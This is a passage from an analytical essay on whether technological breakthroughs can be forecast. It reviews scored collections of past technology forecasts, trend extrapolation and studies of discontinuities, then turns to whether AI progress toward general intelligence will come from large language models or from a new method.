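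Drago also points out that Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim. They begin with technology in general, but when they discuss nuclear power, which many countries have restricted, they say the real test is technology that has an overwhelming advantage and no good substitute. He calls this unfalsifiable because whenever a society does without a technology, they can say its advantage was not large enough. His objection is fair unless they say beforehand which technologies qualify.

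Drago's other examples are weaker evidence against a fixed order. The Greeks built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. The Romans had a concrete that later builders could not reproduce. These cases show that societies can lose technology, not that they can first discover it in a different order. Drago also points out that governments paid for solar and wind power long before either could compete with coal, and that the United States chose to go to the Moon. Such choices affect the order because they can move one line of technology ahead of another, but each technology still needs its components.

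Another critic of the essay relies mostly on political history. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, and may have prevented a nuclear war. This is a powerful reason to think that individuals matter. But a war could have left no one to invent things, and any survivors might still have made the same discoveries in the same order. The critic adds that many small delays and accidents must accumulate until histories diverge. But delays change the order of discovery only if some branches lose more time than others. If every discovery came 200 years late, the order would stay the same.

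Movable type is a better example for the same critic. Chinese printers had it centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but it changed Europe much more than China, partly because European printers needed far fewer characters. Here too, the same invention appeared twice, but people could do more with it in one place than in the other.

### Inevitable and predictable

Even if all these objections fail and the order of discovery is fixed, it does not follow that anyone could know that order in advance. An invention is inevitable at a given time if someone would soon make it regardless of who lived or died, whereas it is predictable if someone could describe it beforehand and give good reasons to expect it. Ogburn and Thomas held that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions exist but unknowable in advance, though Ogburn helped write a large government forecast of technology in 1937.

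People foresaw some inventions before anyone could build them. Between 1786 and 1831, people in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper, so anyone who followed farming could see what inventors were trying to make. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on something like a transistor in 1926, when he almost certainly could not have built one that worked. Failed attempts and early descriptions like these are better evidence of foresight than two successes in the same month, because they show that people had the idea before they could make it work.

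An event can also be predictable without being inevitable. By 1961 NASA could give a reasonable date for a Moon landing, but only because it expected the government to pay for one.

Physicists were already producing X-rays unknowingly by 1890, so if Wilhelm Röntgen had died in 1894, someone else would almost certainly have discovered them within a few years. Yet no surgeon or physicist in 1890 could have forecast them because, as Popper's argument requires, nobody had the concept. A physicist might have predicted that better tubes would reveal something new, but not that surgeons would use it to find bullets.

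## What the record of technology forecasts shows

If experts can foresee inventions, their old forecasts should show it. Single forecasts are weak evidence, because some were wrong, such as the 1940 committee's on gas turbines, and others were right, such as H. G. Wells's on atomic bombs. Several researchers have therefore scored whole collections of old forecasts, but most of them measured something other than the ability to foresee inventions.

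### Precision and recall

Suppose that in 1960 a panel makes 20 forecasts about technology in 2000, and 15 of them come true. The panel's precision, meaning the share of its forecasts that came true, is 75%. In 2000 a historian lists the 50 most important new technologies of those forty years, and the panel's correct forecasts cover 15 of them. If nobody forecast the other 35, then recall, meaning the share of important technologies that anyone forecast, is 30%.

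A forecaster can raise either precision or recall in ways that lower the other. A panel that made 1,000 forecasts might cover 45 of the 50 technologies, for a recall of 90%, but if those were its only correct forecasts, its precision would be 4.5%. A cautious panel that predicted only slightly faster cars and slightly cheaper steel could have perfect precision and almost no recall.

The forecasting claim is about insiders' recall of orthogonal breakthroughs. Suppose 10 of the 50 technologies were orthogonal to the programmes that the first panel's members worked in, and the panel missed all 10. The claim would be true of this panel even though three quarters of its forecasts were right. Low precision would not support the claim either, because it would show that a panel expected technologies that did not arrive, not that it missed ones that did.

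### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how a panel of technologists and futurists rated the list after the century ended. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) explains the method. Eight judges scored each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking, with 3 meaning "not yet". Forecasts with an average score of 2 or lower counted as accurate, and about 45% met that threshold.

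The best forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, while the worst included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, but no more than half were right in any of the other eight fields, which included health, materials and aerospace.

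Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading but rejects it, because Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds that imply a probability of up to 83% each. He infers that they must have thought the first 100 were likelier than that. The inference is reasonable, although Kahn and Wiener also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

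It is harder to say whether 45% is a good result. Nobody asked other well-informed people in 1967 to judge the same 100 innovations, so there is no way to know which ones were obvious at the time.

### Why success rates differ so much

Forecasters of military technology appear to have done far better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines 81 forecasts, nearly all for 2020, drawn from what five writers published in the 1990s, including a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true, and the average score was 0.76.

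The 1990s writers often predicted things that armies already wanted and engineers were already working on, such as laser-guided tank rounds, robot scout vehicles and swarms of armed drones. Members of a research programme usually know a lot about where it is going, as Newton did with his work on the planets, so we would expect forecasts of this kind to score well even if the forecasting claim were true.

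Some of the 81 forecasts also contradicted each other. A reader in 2000 could have found one writer who expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another who expected no such guns on any air or ground platform. Kott and Perconti give a still higher figure, 89%, for forecasts that pointed towards promising and active areas of research, but a technology can stay promising for decades without working. Both men worked for the Army Research Laboratory, which has an interest in showing that long-range planning is worthwhile.

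Other results for long-range forecasts are much worse. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which 14% of technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead succeeded. Much of the gap probably comes from how the studies scored forecasts. If someone in 1990 forecast a device for 2020 and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct because the device existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because it was off by 15 years, and they allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's time span, which here is nine years.

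Which rule is better depends on what the forecast is for. A government deciding whether to prepare for a weapon mainly needs to know that it is coming, while an investor can lose everything by being ten years early. The essay *Timing Technology* argues that technologists are often right about what will become possible and wrong about when. Its main example is the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers in the 1980s expected something like today's broadband and smartphones, though other people made most of the money from them. People had imagined virtual reality by the 1950s, more than half a century before computers and screens were good enough. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, said that someone could have built his headset in 2008 for about $500, but nobody was paying attention.

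These examples come from one industry and were chosen because they fit the essay's argument. They also concern devices that computer engineers were trying to build, so they show good foresight within a programme rather than across programmes.

### Trend analysis and expert opinion

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), the largest of these studies, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, most of them from the 1960s to the 1980s, and could verify 435. Only 128 of these were about technology, and the others covered subjects such as population and the economy. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the time span on either side of the predicted date, or within the forecaster's own range of dates. Overall, 35% succeeded, compared with 37% of those about technology.

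| Method | Verified forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

Mullins concludes that trend analysis is more accurate than expert opinion. The difference is large, but it may have as much to do with the documents as with the methods. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a 1964 RAND Corporation report. Half of the quantitative trend forecasts came from a United Nations study of urban and rural populations, and predicting a city's population is a different task from predicting what someone will invent. Another 28 came from a NASA study of space, whose forecasts had a success rate of 68%. Without the NASA study, the rate for quantitative trend analysis falls to 37%, about the same as for models.

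The study's other main conclusion, that every method beats guessing, does not follow from its test. Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, then checked whether any method did significantly worse. None did, but that is no evidence that any method does better than guessing. The experts' 16% success rate was below the rate for guesses, and the test showed only that a gap this size could easily be chance.

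In the study, forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded as often as those for ten, but the permitted error grew with the time span. A forecast for ten years ahead could be off by three years, and one for 30 years ahead by nine. The equal success rates therefore don't show that long-range forecasts are as accurate as short-range ones.

### What the scores leave out

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it. He had hoped to learn how much to trust forecasts of ten years or more, and concluded that very little can be learned from past forecasting exercises.

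Vague wording makes some forecasts hard to check. The RAND experts predicted a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. This could describe the internet in any of three decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. They also expected soldiers to have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had existed since 1942, so they must have meant something else. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if nobody collected the necessary figures at the right time.

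Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% confident in each, but badly overconfident if they were 90% confident. Without a baseline, a forecaster can also score well by choosing easy questions, such as whether the world's population will still exceed five billion in ten years. Muehlhauser is not convinced by the baseline Mullins uses, an estimate of how well random guessing would do. He adds that the original forecasters had little reason to try hard, since they seldom expected anyone to check, and that very few studies are designed to establish why some forecasts did better than others.

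These objections are mostly about precision. Kott and Perconti describe a "far more profound limitation" of their study and the whole literature, which is that nobody counted the technologies that arrived without a forecast. They consider missing a technology as serious as making a false prediction, because a country that fails to anticipate an important weapon may face an enemy who has it.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Expertise in the specific subject made no difference to accuracy, so the study does not show that insiders are at a disadvantage. Wise also found that predictions of a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions of the technology itself, which agrees with Rosenberg's accounts of radio and the computer.

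### The report of 1937

Measuring recall means starting with the breakthroughs and looking for earlier forecasts of them. A popular report to test this way is *Technological Trends and National Policy*, which William Ogburn directed for the American government in 1937. It ran to 450,000 words, according to Time's *Whither Technology?* Ogburn was well qualified. He had published his list of duplicate inventions fifteen years earlier, and according to *Innovation Without the Word* (2013), he and his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan were among the first academics to study technological innovation systematically.

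Sceptics often claim that it missed nuclear energy, radar, jet engines, antibiotics and computers, all of which arrived within about ten years. The easiest part to check is the shortlist of 13 inventions that the government's experts urged planners to study at once. Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937) quoted their view that these "may soon be widely used". The 13 were:

- the mechanical cotton picker, tray agriculture (growing plants without soil) and synthetic rubber
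- plastics, artificial fibres made from cellulose, and petrol made from coal
- air conditioning, prefabricated houses and the car trailer
- television, facsimile transmission and the photoelectric cell
- aircraft that could take off and land steeply

This shortlist includes none of the five famous omissions, but its precision was respectable. By 1960 Americans were widely using at least seven of the 13 items: cotton pickers, synthetic rubber, plastics, air conditioning, trailers, television and photoelectric cells.

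But the shortlist was meant for inventions close to widespread use, so any discussion of atomic power as a distant possibility would have belonged elsewhere in the 450,000 words. The shortlist is good evidence that the experts did not tell planners to prepare for any of the five, but not that they never mentioned them. Checking the popular version would require searching the whole text.

The five cases also differ in what a committee could have known in the summer of 1937. The British and American armed forces were already testing radar in secret, so a public report could hardly have recommended it. Nobody had yet combined fission and the chain reaction, the two ideas behind nuclear energy. For the other three, there was public evidence to find. Alexander Fleming had published his discovery of penicillin in 1929, Frank Whittle had applied for his jet patent in 1930, and radio engineers were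 already using the vacuum tubes that would go into the first electronic computers.

A committee that read widely enough might therefore have included jets and antibiotics. But in 1937 there were many other neglected papers and unbuilt patents that looked at least as promising as Fleming's and Whittle's, and most of them led to nothing. A list long enough to include jets and antibiotics would also have included many failures, so the committee could probably have improved its recall only by losing much of its precision.

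The experts could shortlist an invention without understanding what it would be for. Facsimile transmission was on the shortlist. Ten years later, in a 1947 passage reproduced in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*, Ogburn discussed sending newspapers by radio to a machine in the home. He could not say how much use it would have, since a printed newspaper was a cheap substitute. The fax machine became common in offices in the 1980s, but for sending letters and contracts.

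### Light pipes in 1967

Kahn and Wiener's list does better on at least one major breakthrough. Entry 71 predicts cheap, high-capacity communication across the world and into homes and businesses, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes" (now called optical fibres). The entry appeared 21 years before the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened, and it linked lasers with optical fibres, a connection Bell's patent lawyers had failed to make.

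The same entry describes roughly what the internet would run on but doesn't mention web pages or search engines, so whether it also foresaw the internet is a matter of judgment. Another of the best-rated entries predicts many uses for lasers in sensing, measuring, communication, cutting, welding, power transmission, illumination and defence, a range so broad that the prediction could hardly have failed. Broad entries make both precision and recall look better than they are, because one vague sentence can be counted as predicting a dozen later inventions. A fair test would need an independent list of breakthroughs and a rule, fixed in advance, for how closely a forecast must match.

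### A count of expected and unexpected links

Kwon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Suspense and Surprise in the Book of Technology*, come closer to such a test, though with a computer model in place of human forecasters. They sorted American patents up to 2015 into 438 technology classes and asked which pairs of classes would appear together in a patent for the first time. Their model predicts the number of patents that combine classes A and B as

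N_AB = N_A × N_B × exp(c₀ + c₁S_AB),

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of patents in each class, S_AB measures how similar the contexts are in which the two classes appear, and c₀ and c₁ are constants estimated from existing combinations. Two busy classes that turn up in similar company, such as telegraphy and television, get a high score. The model counts a link as expected once the pair's rank passes a threshold.

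By 2015, inventors had connected 63,696 of the 95,703 possible pairs. The model had predicted 53,533 of these links, or 84%, at some time before they appeared. Its recall is about 74% if one counts only the links it still predicted in the year before they appeared.

This is much better than the forecasting claim would suggest, but the model achieved it with low precision. At any time, around 20,000 pairs were above the threshold and still unconnected. Even if every new link in an average year had come from this pool, fewer than one in twenty of those pairs would have become connected that year. Kwon and colleagues also chose the threshold that best separated links from non-links, which requires knowing the outcomes.

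The links that the model missed were more likely to involve advanced fields such as nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. But patents with surprising links were less likely than average to be among the most cited 5%, and those with the most surprising links were the least likely to be. Shi and Evans found nearly the opposite for improbable combinations. The two studies measure different things, since Kwon and colleagues looked only at the first time two very broad classes were combined, which may be long before anyone combines them successfully.

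Predicting a link between two classes is also much less than predicting a breakthrough. Thomas Edison's light bulb, for example, combined the classes for electric lamps and distillation, but someone who knew beforehand that the two would be combined still would not have known what to build. And the 438 classes include nanotechnology, which no forecaster in 1900 would have listed.

### What a trend line can supply

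The best-supported finding in this record is that forecasters do better in computing and communication than in other fields. Albright found this, and so did Kott and Perconti, who looked at different forecasters and decades. In Kott and Perconti's study of military forecasts, the average score was 0.87 for information technologies, such as sensors and command systems, and 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. They quote Albright's explanation that by 1967 the technologies behind computers and communication already showed sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost, but they think the reasons are far from obvious.

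When a trend of this kind exists, extrapolating it can produce a forecast together with an honest estimate of its error. Suppose the cost of a component has fallen by an average of 10% a year for m years. In any one year the change in the logarithm of the cost differs from its average by a random amount with standard deviation σ, independent of the year before. A forecast of the logarithm h years ahead then has an error with a standard deviation of

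σ × √(h + h²/m).

The h under the root comes from future random variation, and h²/m comes from not knowing the true average rate exactly. If σ is 0.15 and there are 20 years of records, the standard deviation for a forecast ten years ahead is about 0.58. The central forecast is 35% of today's cost, with roughly a two-thirds chance that the true figure will lie between 20% and 62%. A factory owner can plan with that range, though it is wide. The calculation assumes that the future will resemble the past, so it allows for ordinary variation around the trend but not for the trend ending.

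A trend can also show when an earlier conclusion will need rechecking. Edgar Buckingham's 1923 case against the jet assumed a flying speed of 250 miles per hour. If speeds rise by 4% a year, they double in about 18 years, so a forecaster could have expected to need a new calculation for 500 miles per hour by 1941, though the trend could not supply the physics for it.

A growth curve does not show which technology will continue it. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations and the fibre-optic cable of 1988 had room for 40,000, an average growth of about 29% a year. Someone who had guessed that rate in 1966 could have predicted the capacity of the 1988 cable without knowing that it would be made of glass. The same forecast would have fitted a better copper cable, a satellite or something nobody had thought of. Kahn and Wiener could name light pipes in 1967 presumably because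 laboratories were already working on them, and data on copper cables would not have given them the idea.

Extrapolation cannot help forecast a technology that creates its own measure of progress. In 1890 doctors could not see the bones of a living patient, so there was no record of how clearly they could see them. That record began with Wilhelm Röntgen's X-ray photograph of his wife's hand.

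## Whether the next advance in AI will come from outside current methods

Most leading AI systems are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text. Their abilities have grown as companies have spent more on computing power, so forecasters have trends to extend. Some researchers expect these trends to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Others expect AGI to need a method that the leading companies are not using. This disagreement makes AI a current test of whether forecasts made within a research programme miss breakthroughs from outside it.

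### How neural networks came to prevail

For decades most AI researchers favoured symbolic AI, in which people write rules and facts for a computer to reason with. Neural networks, which learn from examples, date from the 1950s, but only a minority of researchers worked on them, partly because they did not work very well. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, recalls that researchers in the late 1980s could train networks only about three layers deep. In deeper networks, the corrections that passed back through the layers shrank to nothing or grew out of control.

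Even researchers who wanted computers to learn from data did not rely on large networks. In 2007 the winning entry in Netflix's contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 models of several kinds, including networks with only two layers. Nobody had a standard way to use much more computing power to improve a single model.

That changed around 2012, when a deep network called AlexNet won an image-labelling contest. Researchers at the University of Toronto had trained it on two graphics cards built for video games. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, and tested it mainly on translation.

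| Advance | Prevailing programme | Different purpose? | Different knowledge? | Outsiders? | Different measure? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks | Symbolic AI | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Orthogonal |
| Graphics chips | Neural-network research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Orthogonal |
| Transformer | Earlier neural networks for language | No | No | No | No | Not orthogonal |

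Writing better rules would not have produced a network that learns its own. Improving those networks would not have produced the graphics chip, which existed because people bought it to play games. Researchers deliberately used the chips to train networks, much as engineers chose Teflon for gaskets after its accidental discovery. The transformer's inventors were trying to improve neural networks for language and judged them by the usual translation scores, though the result may look like a lucky by-product to someone who wanted a chatbot.

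Symbolic researchers missed the rise of neural networks even though they knew of the method, which was decades old. They thought it unpromising, and the results of the time supported that view. Yudkowsky thinks that only a small group of leading neural-network researchers could have foreseen the shift to neural networks, and only a few years ahead.

### The dispute of 2021

Yudkowsky uses this history to argue against forecasts of AGI. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would perform 10 trillion operations per second by about 2010, his estimate for the human brain, and that human-level AI would arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive. Moravec had a graph only of available computing power, but Yudkowsky argues that the date also depends on how much people know about building minds and how much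 computing power they need at each level of knowledge.

In 2020 a report for Open Philanthropy gave 2050 as its median date for AGI, based on the computing needed to train a network the size of a brain. It assumed that better algorithms would halve this requirement every two to three years. Between 2006 and 2021 that would mean five to seven and a half halvings, so the methods of 2006 should have been able to match the AI of 2021 with 32 to about 180 times as much computing power. Yudkowsky does not believe this, because the networks of 2006 gained little from extra computing power. This is a good objection to extending a trend across a change of method.

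He concluded that if AGI arrived around 2040, it would come by a route that the forecasters did not know how to take. He allowed that AGI might use known methods if it arrived by 2025, so he was not claiming that those methods had to fail. He suspected that enlarging the GPT models of the time would bring little improvement beyond the next version, but LLMs have since improved far beyond that point. Developers also added new training methods, so this progress is not a clean test of size alone.

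Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected fewer surprises. In a conversation published in 2021, he discussed with Cotra and Yudkowsky whether AI was more like an "innovation" or an "industry". He argued that innovations usually start small, with little effect. By the time one matters to the economy, many people are improving it, and its progress becomes regular. He thought deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, had already reached this stage, because new ideas increasingly brought gains that developers could also get from a modestly larger model.

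They disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Christiano replied that few people had worked on Go programs before, which left room for a jump. He also estimated the size of the jump. Go programs had been gaining about 200 rating points a year, and AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of about five, which put it 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for better hardware and other complications, he settled on about ten years. Yudkowsky worried that somebody had picked a favourable measure in hindsight, but Christiano's graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo's win.

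Yudkowsky also objected more broadly that a small technical change can have a huge effect. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he points out that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain machinery but far less than 10% of humans' effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers aim for it directly and so should find the intermediate steps. This is plausible for steps that developers can measure, but the maze experiment showed that a method can do badly on their measures until it is nearly complete.

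Christiano's and Yudkowsky's positions are more compatible than they appear in their debate. Christiano is mainly concerned with how large the steps in AI progress are, and Yudkowsky with whether anyone can foresee which method will produce the next advance and when. A method from outside current research could perform poorly at first, improve for years and overtake the existing one without a sudden jump.

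### Counting jumps in other technologies

The fullest evidence on how often technology jumps is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts. It collected inventions that might have caused a jump, chose measures such as the longest bridge span, and extended each past trend to calculate how many years early each advance came. For example, if a measure stands at 600 and rises by 2 a year, it should take 100 years to reach 800. If it gets there in five, the advance came 95 years early.

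A study of 38 trends found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, caused by 63 events. Many of these jumps were found in patchy data. Only ten events caused a jump of at least 100 years in a trend clear enough for the researchers to be confident about it. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained such a jump, and on average these jumps made up 14% of a trend's total progress.

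These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps. Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* used a separate sample and found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. This figure counts technologies rather than trends, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier rates.

Grace's survey, *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), gives some support to Christiano's view that jumps are rarer in the things people care most about. Product features that were not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. However, Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question.

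She also leaves open how often a new kind of technology causes the jump. By a rough count, it did in five of the ten clearest cases. Two telegraph cables and the first non-stop transatlantic flight beat ships, nuclear weapons beat chemical explosives, and the intercontinental missile beat the aeroplane. The other five were a pyramid, a ship, a bridge, a long-range gun and a superconductor that followed the discovery of a related material a year earlier. So a jump is not a reliable sign that an advance came from outside existing methods.

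An orthogonal breakthrough can take over a field while the field's main measure of performance barely departs from its trend, so a smooth curve is not a reliable sign that progress came from existing methods. AI Impacts found no jump in telecommunications capacity between 1840 and 2015 equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, even though glass fibres and lasers replaced copper during that time. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in image labelling, although that trend covered just two years.

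The change may show up later as faster growth. Rick Korzekwa, in another post for AI Impacts, reports that telecommunications performance doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years afterwards. A forecast that extended the old trend would have been about right at the changeover, but too low by a factor of 16 twelve years later.

Some jumps were also predictable to anyone who followed more than one field. Grace points out that a missile which coasts across the Atlantic has to travel at several thousand knots, far faster than any aircraft of the 1950s. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, so people who followed both, unlike engineers who followed only aircraft, could have predicted a huge jump in speed as soon as rockets had enough range.

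### Calls for a new approach

Some researchers, including Steven Byrnes, expect AI to change methods again. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. His main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a learning algorithm that nobody has worked out. He argues that some algorithm must be able to found companies and invent sciences, since people can do both.

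Byrnes guesses that the new method will arrive in 5 to 25 years and will need about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card. He also thinks getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence may take no more than 30 person-years of research. If he is right, forecasters who track LLM spending would get almost no warning.

The cortex shows that such an algorithm exists, but not that it is simple or that someone will find it soon. Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with huge profits at stake, but answers that hard problems can resist even great rewards. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that dates from 1859. A proof made with AI has since settled it, in November 2026, but the long wait still shows that fame and a large prize do not guarantee a quick solution.

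Learning from the brain could also produce an unusual jump. *Discontinuous paths* suggests that copying a finished design can bring a sudden gain, because the copier does not have to develop it step by step. The argument is about emulating a whole brain, but it would apply to part of Byrnes's scenario if neuroscientists worked out the cortex's algorithm.

A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* objected that several alternatives to the transformer now match its performance without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the alternatives may share a limit. The reply is convincing because these designs are all neural networks that learn in much the same way, so their similar scores are weak evidence of how a method that learns differently would perform.

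Other critics want a smaller change. According to *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but not LLMs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. The successor to the LLM that LeCun has in mind could therefore be orthogonal to work on LLMs but come directly from work on deep learning.

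Alexander argues that even a major change of method could come soon. Suppose today is a random moment in the gap between two such changes. If the last one was t years ago, the chance that the next comes within r years is

r / (t + r).

A simple formula estimates the chance of another major advance from the time since the last one. The transformer appeared nine years ago, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For a change as large as deep learning, dated here to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in a little over five years. The formula is useful for someone who knows nothing else, but the result depends on which advances count. If the reasoning methods of 2024 were as important as the transformer, only two years have passed since the last such advance, and the chance of another within three years rises to 60%.

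Alexander also expects companies to try new methods when the old one stops improving, so that progress continues at about the same rate. Gwern Branwen's *Technology Forecasting* gives a general reason for this. There are usually many possible methods of reaching a goal, and only one has to work. If five independent methods each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. Real methods often share obstacles, which makes the true chance lower. Even so, someone could correctly forecast AGI without knowing how anyone will build it, just as Mervin Kelly expected a replacement for the vacuum tube before his group had a design.

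### What recent gains show

In 2022 Christiano and Yudkowsky gave odds on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that both companies' systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for expecting faster progress. But OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning LLM, so the unexpected advance came from within the prevailing research programme.

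Scores have risen even faster on a newer test, ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments where it has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. When the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

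This is strong evidence that LLMs had not reached their limit on unfamiliar problems in March. The difference between the two setups also shows that the engineering around a model can matter a great deal. But the scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from scale and how much from new ideas inside OpenAI. They also don't settle Byrnes's prediction, because his standard for AGI includes founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

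Gains from LLMs cannot rule out a later advance from another method, because those gains are nearly as likely if such an advance is coming. Suppose someone thinks LLMs are equally likely to lead all the way to AGI or to be overtaken by another method in the 2030s. If she would have given gains this large an 80% chance in the first case and a 60% chance in the second, seeing them should raise her probability that LLMs lead all the way from 50% to only 57%.

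Forecasters may learn little about a programme's rivals from the programme's own progress. For example, Korzekwa notes that steamships cut the time of a transatlantic crossing by a factor of four over roughly a century. During that century, the telegraph overtook steamships for sending messages, and aeroplanes first crossed the Atlantic.

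## Whether a capable planner could map technology in advance

The case against any map of future technology has three premises:

1. Major breakthroughs are orthogonal to the prevailing research programme.
2. Members of a programme cannot forecast breakthroughs that are orthogonal to it.
3. Every planner is in the same position as the members of some programme.

If all three are true, no planner can map technology in advance, because any map would leave out the major breakthroughs.

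Schwichtenberg argues in *No one can predict how progress is going to happen* that progress is fundamentally unpredictable, which is why most attempts to manage it make it worse. His example is Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures. He imagines a government that decides to produce a picture of a skull. Experts rate every picture from 0 to 100 for likeness to a skull and throw away any that shows no progress. None of the pictures that actually led to Picbreeder's skull would have passed.

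His officials fail because likeness to a skull is a deceptive measure, as is closeness to the exit in the maze experiment. Someone who understood how the software turns one picture into another could have chosen a better measure. The example therefore supports his conclusion only if every official has to use the deceptive one, which is roughly premise 3.

Premises 1 and 2 are at best partly true, since the turbojet was only partly orthogonal and Mervin Kelly foresaw the transistor in outline. Even if both premises were always true, the argument would still need premise 3.

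### A planner who knows every programme

A breakthrough would be hidden from a planner who knew every research programme only if it were orthogonal to all of them. Each of the five inventions examined earlier was close to some existing line of work, as X-rays were to cathode-ray research. Five famous cases are a small sample, but premise 3 doesn't follow from the other two premises anyway. Even if every programme has some breakthroughs orthogonal to it, each of those breakthroughs could be close to another programme.

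Human planners come close to fitting premise 3. Polanyi (1962) observed in *The Republic of Science* that no single scientist soundly understands more than a tiny fraction of science. Scientists can also judge work in the fields next to their own, and these overlapping neighbourhoods together stretch from astronomy to medicine. Scientists can therefore collectively form opinions that none of them could form alone. A committee covers more neighbourhoods than one person, and an AI model trained on the literature of nearly every field covers more than any committee.

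Such a model would still have gaps. Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, held that nobody can fully write down the methods of research, so scientists have to learn them as apprentices. Some knowledge is also secret, as radar was in 1937. But a planner does not need a practitioner's skill to notice that a discovery in one field is needed in another.

### What reading cannot supply

In 1890 a planner could have read every physics journal and every surgical textbook without finding a description of X-rays. Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that a future superintelligence would face the same limit. Nobody can deduce all of science from first principles, because it depends on many facts that someone has to observe, sometimes over a long time.

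Nielsen's best example is the atomic bomb. Two inert lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, can destroy a city when brought together. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American officer of the Second World War, said "as an expert in explosives" that the bomb would never go off. He had taught physics and chemistry, and he was right by the standards of ordinary explosives. A planner in 1930, before the discovery of the neutron, could not have made a much better forecast.

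A planner can still organise the search for facts that nobody has predicted. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome worked through the periodic table, bombarding elements with neutrons, and split uranium without realising it. Fermi had not predicted fission, but a plan to try every element was enough to produce it.

Experiments also take time, however fast the planner thinks. Suppose a drug needs one year of thought and four years of trials. An agent that thinks a thousand times as fast will finish in just over four years instead of five. If thought takes up a fraction f of a project and the agent thinks s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

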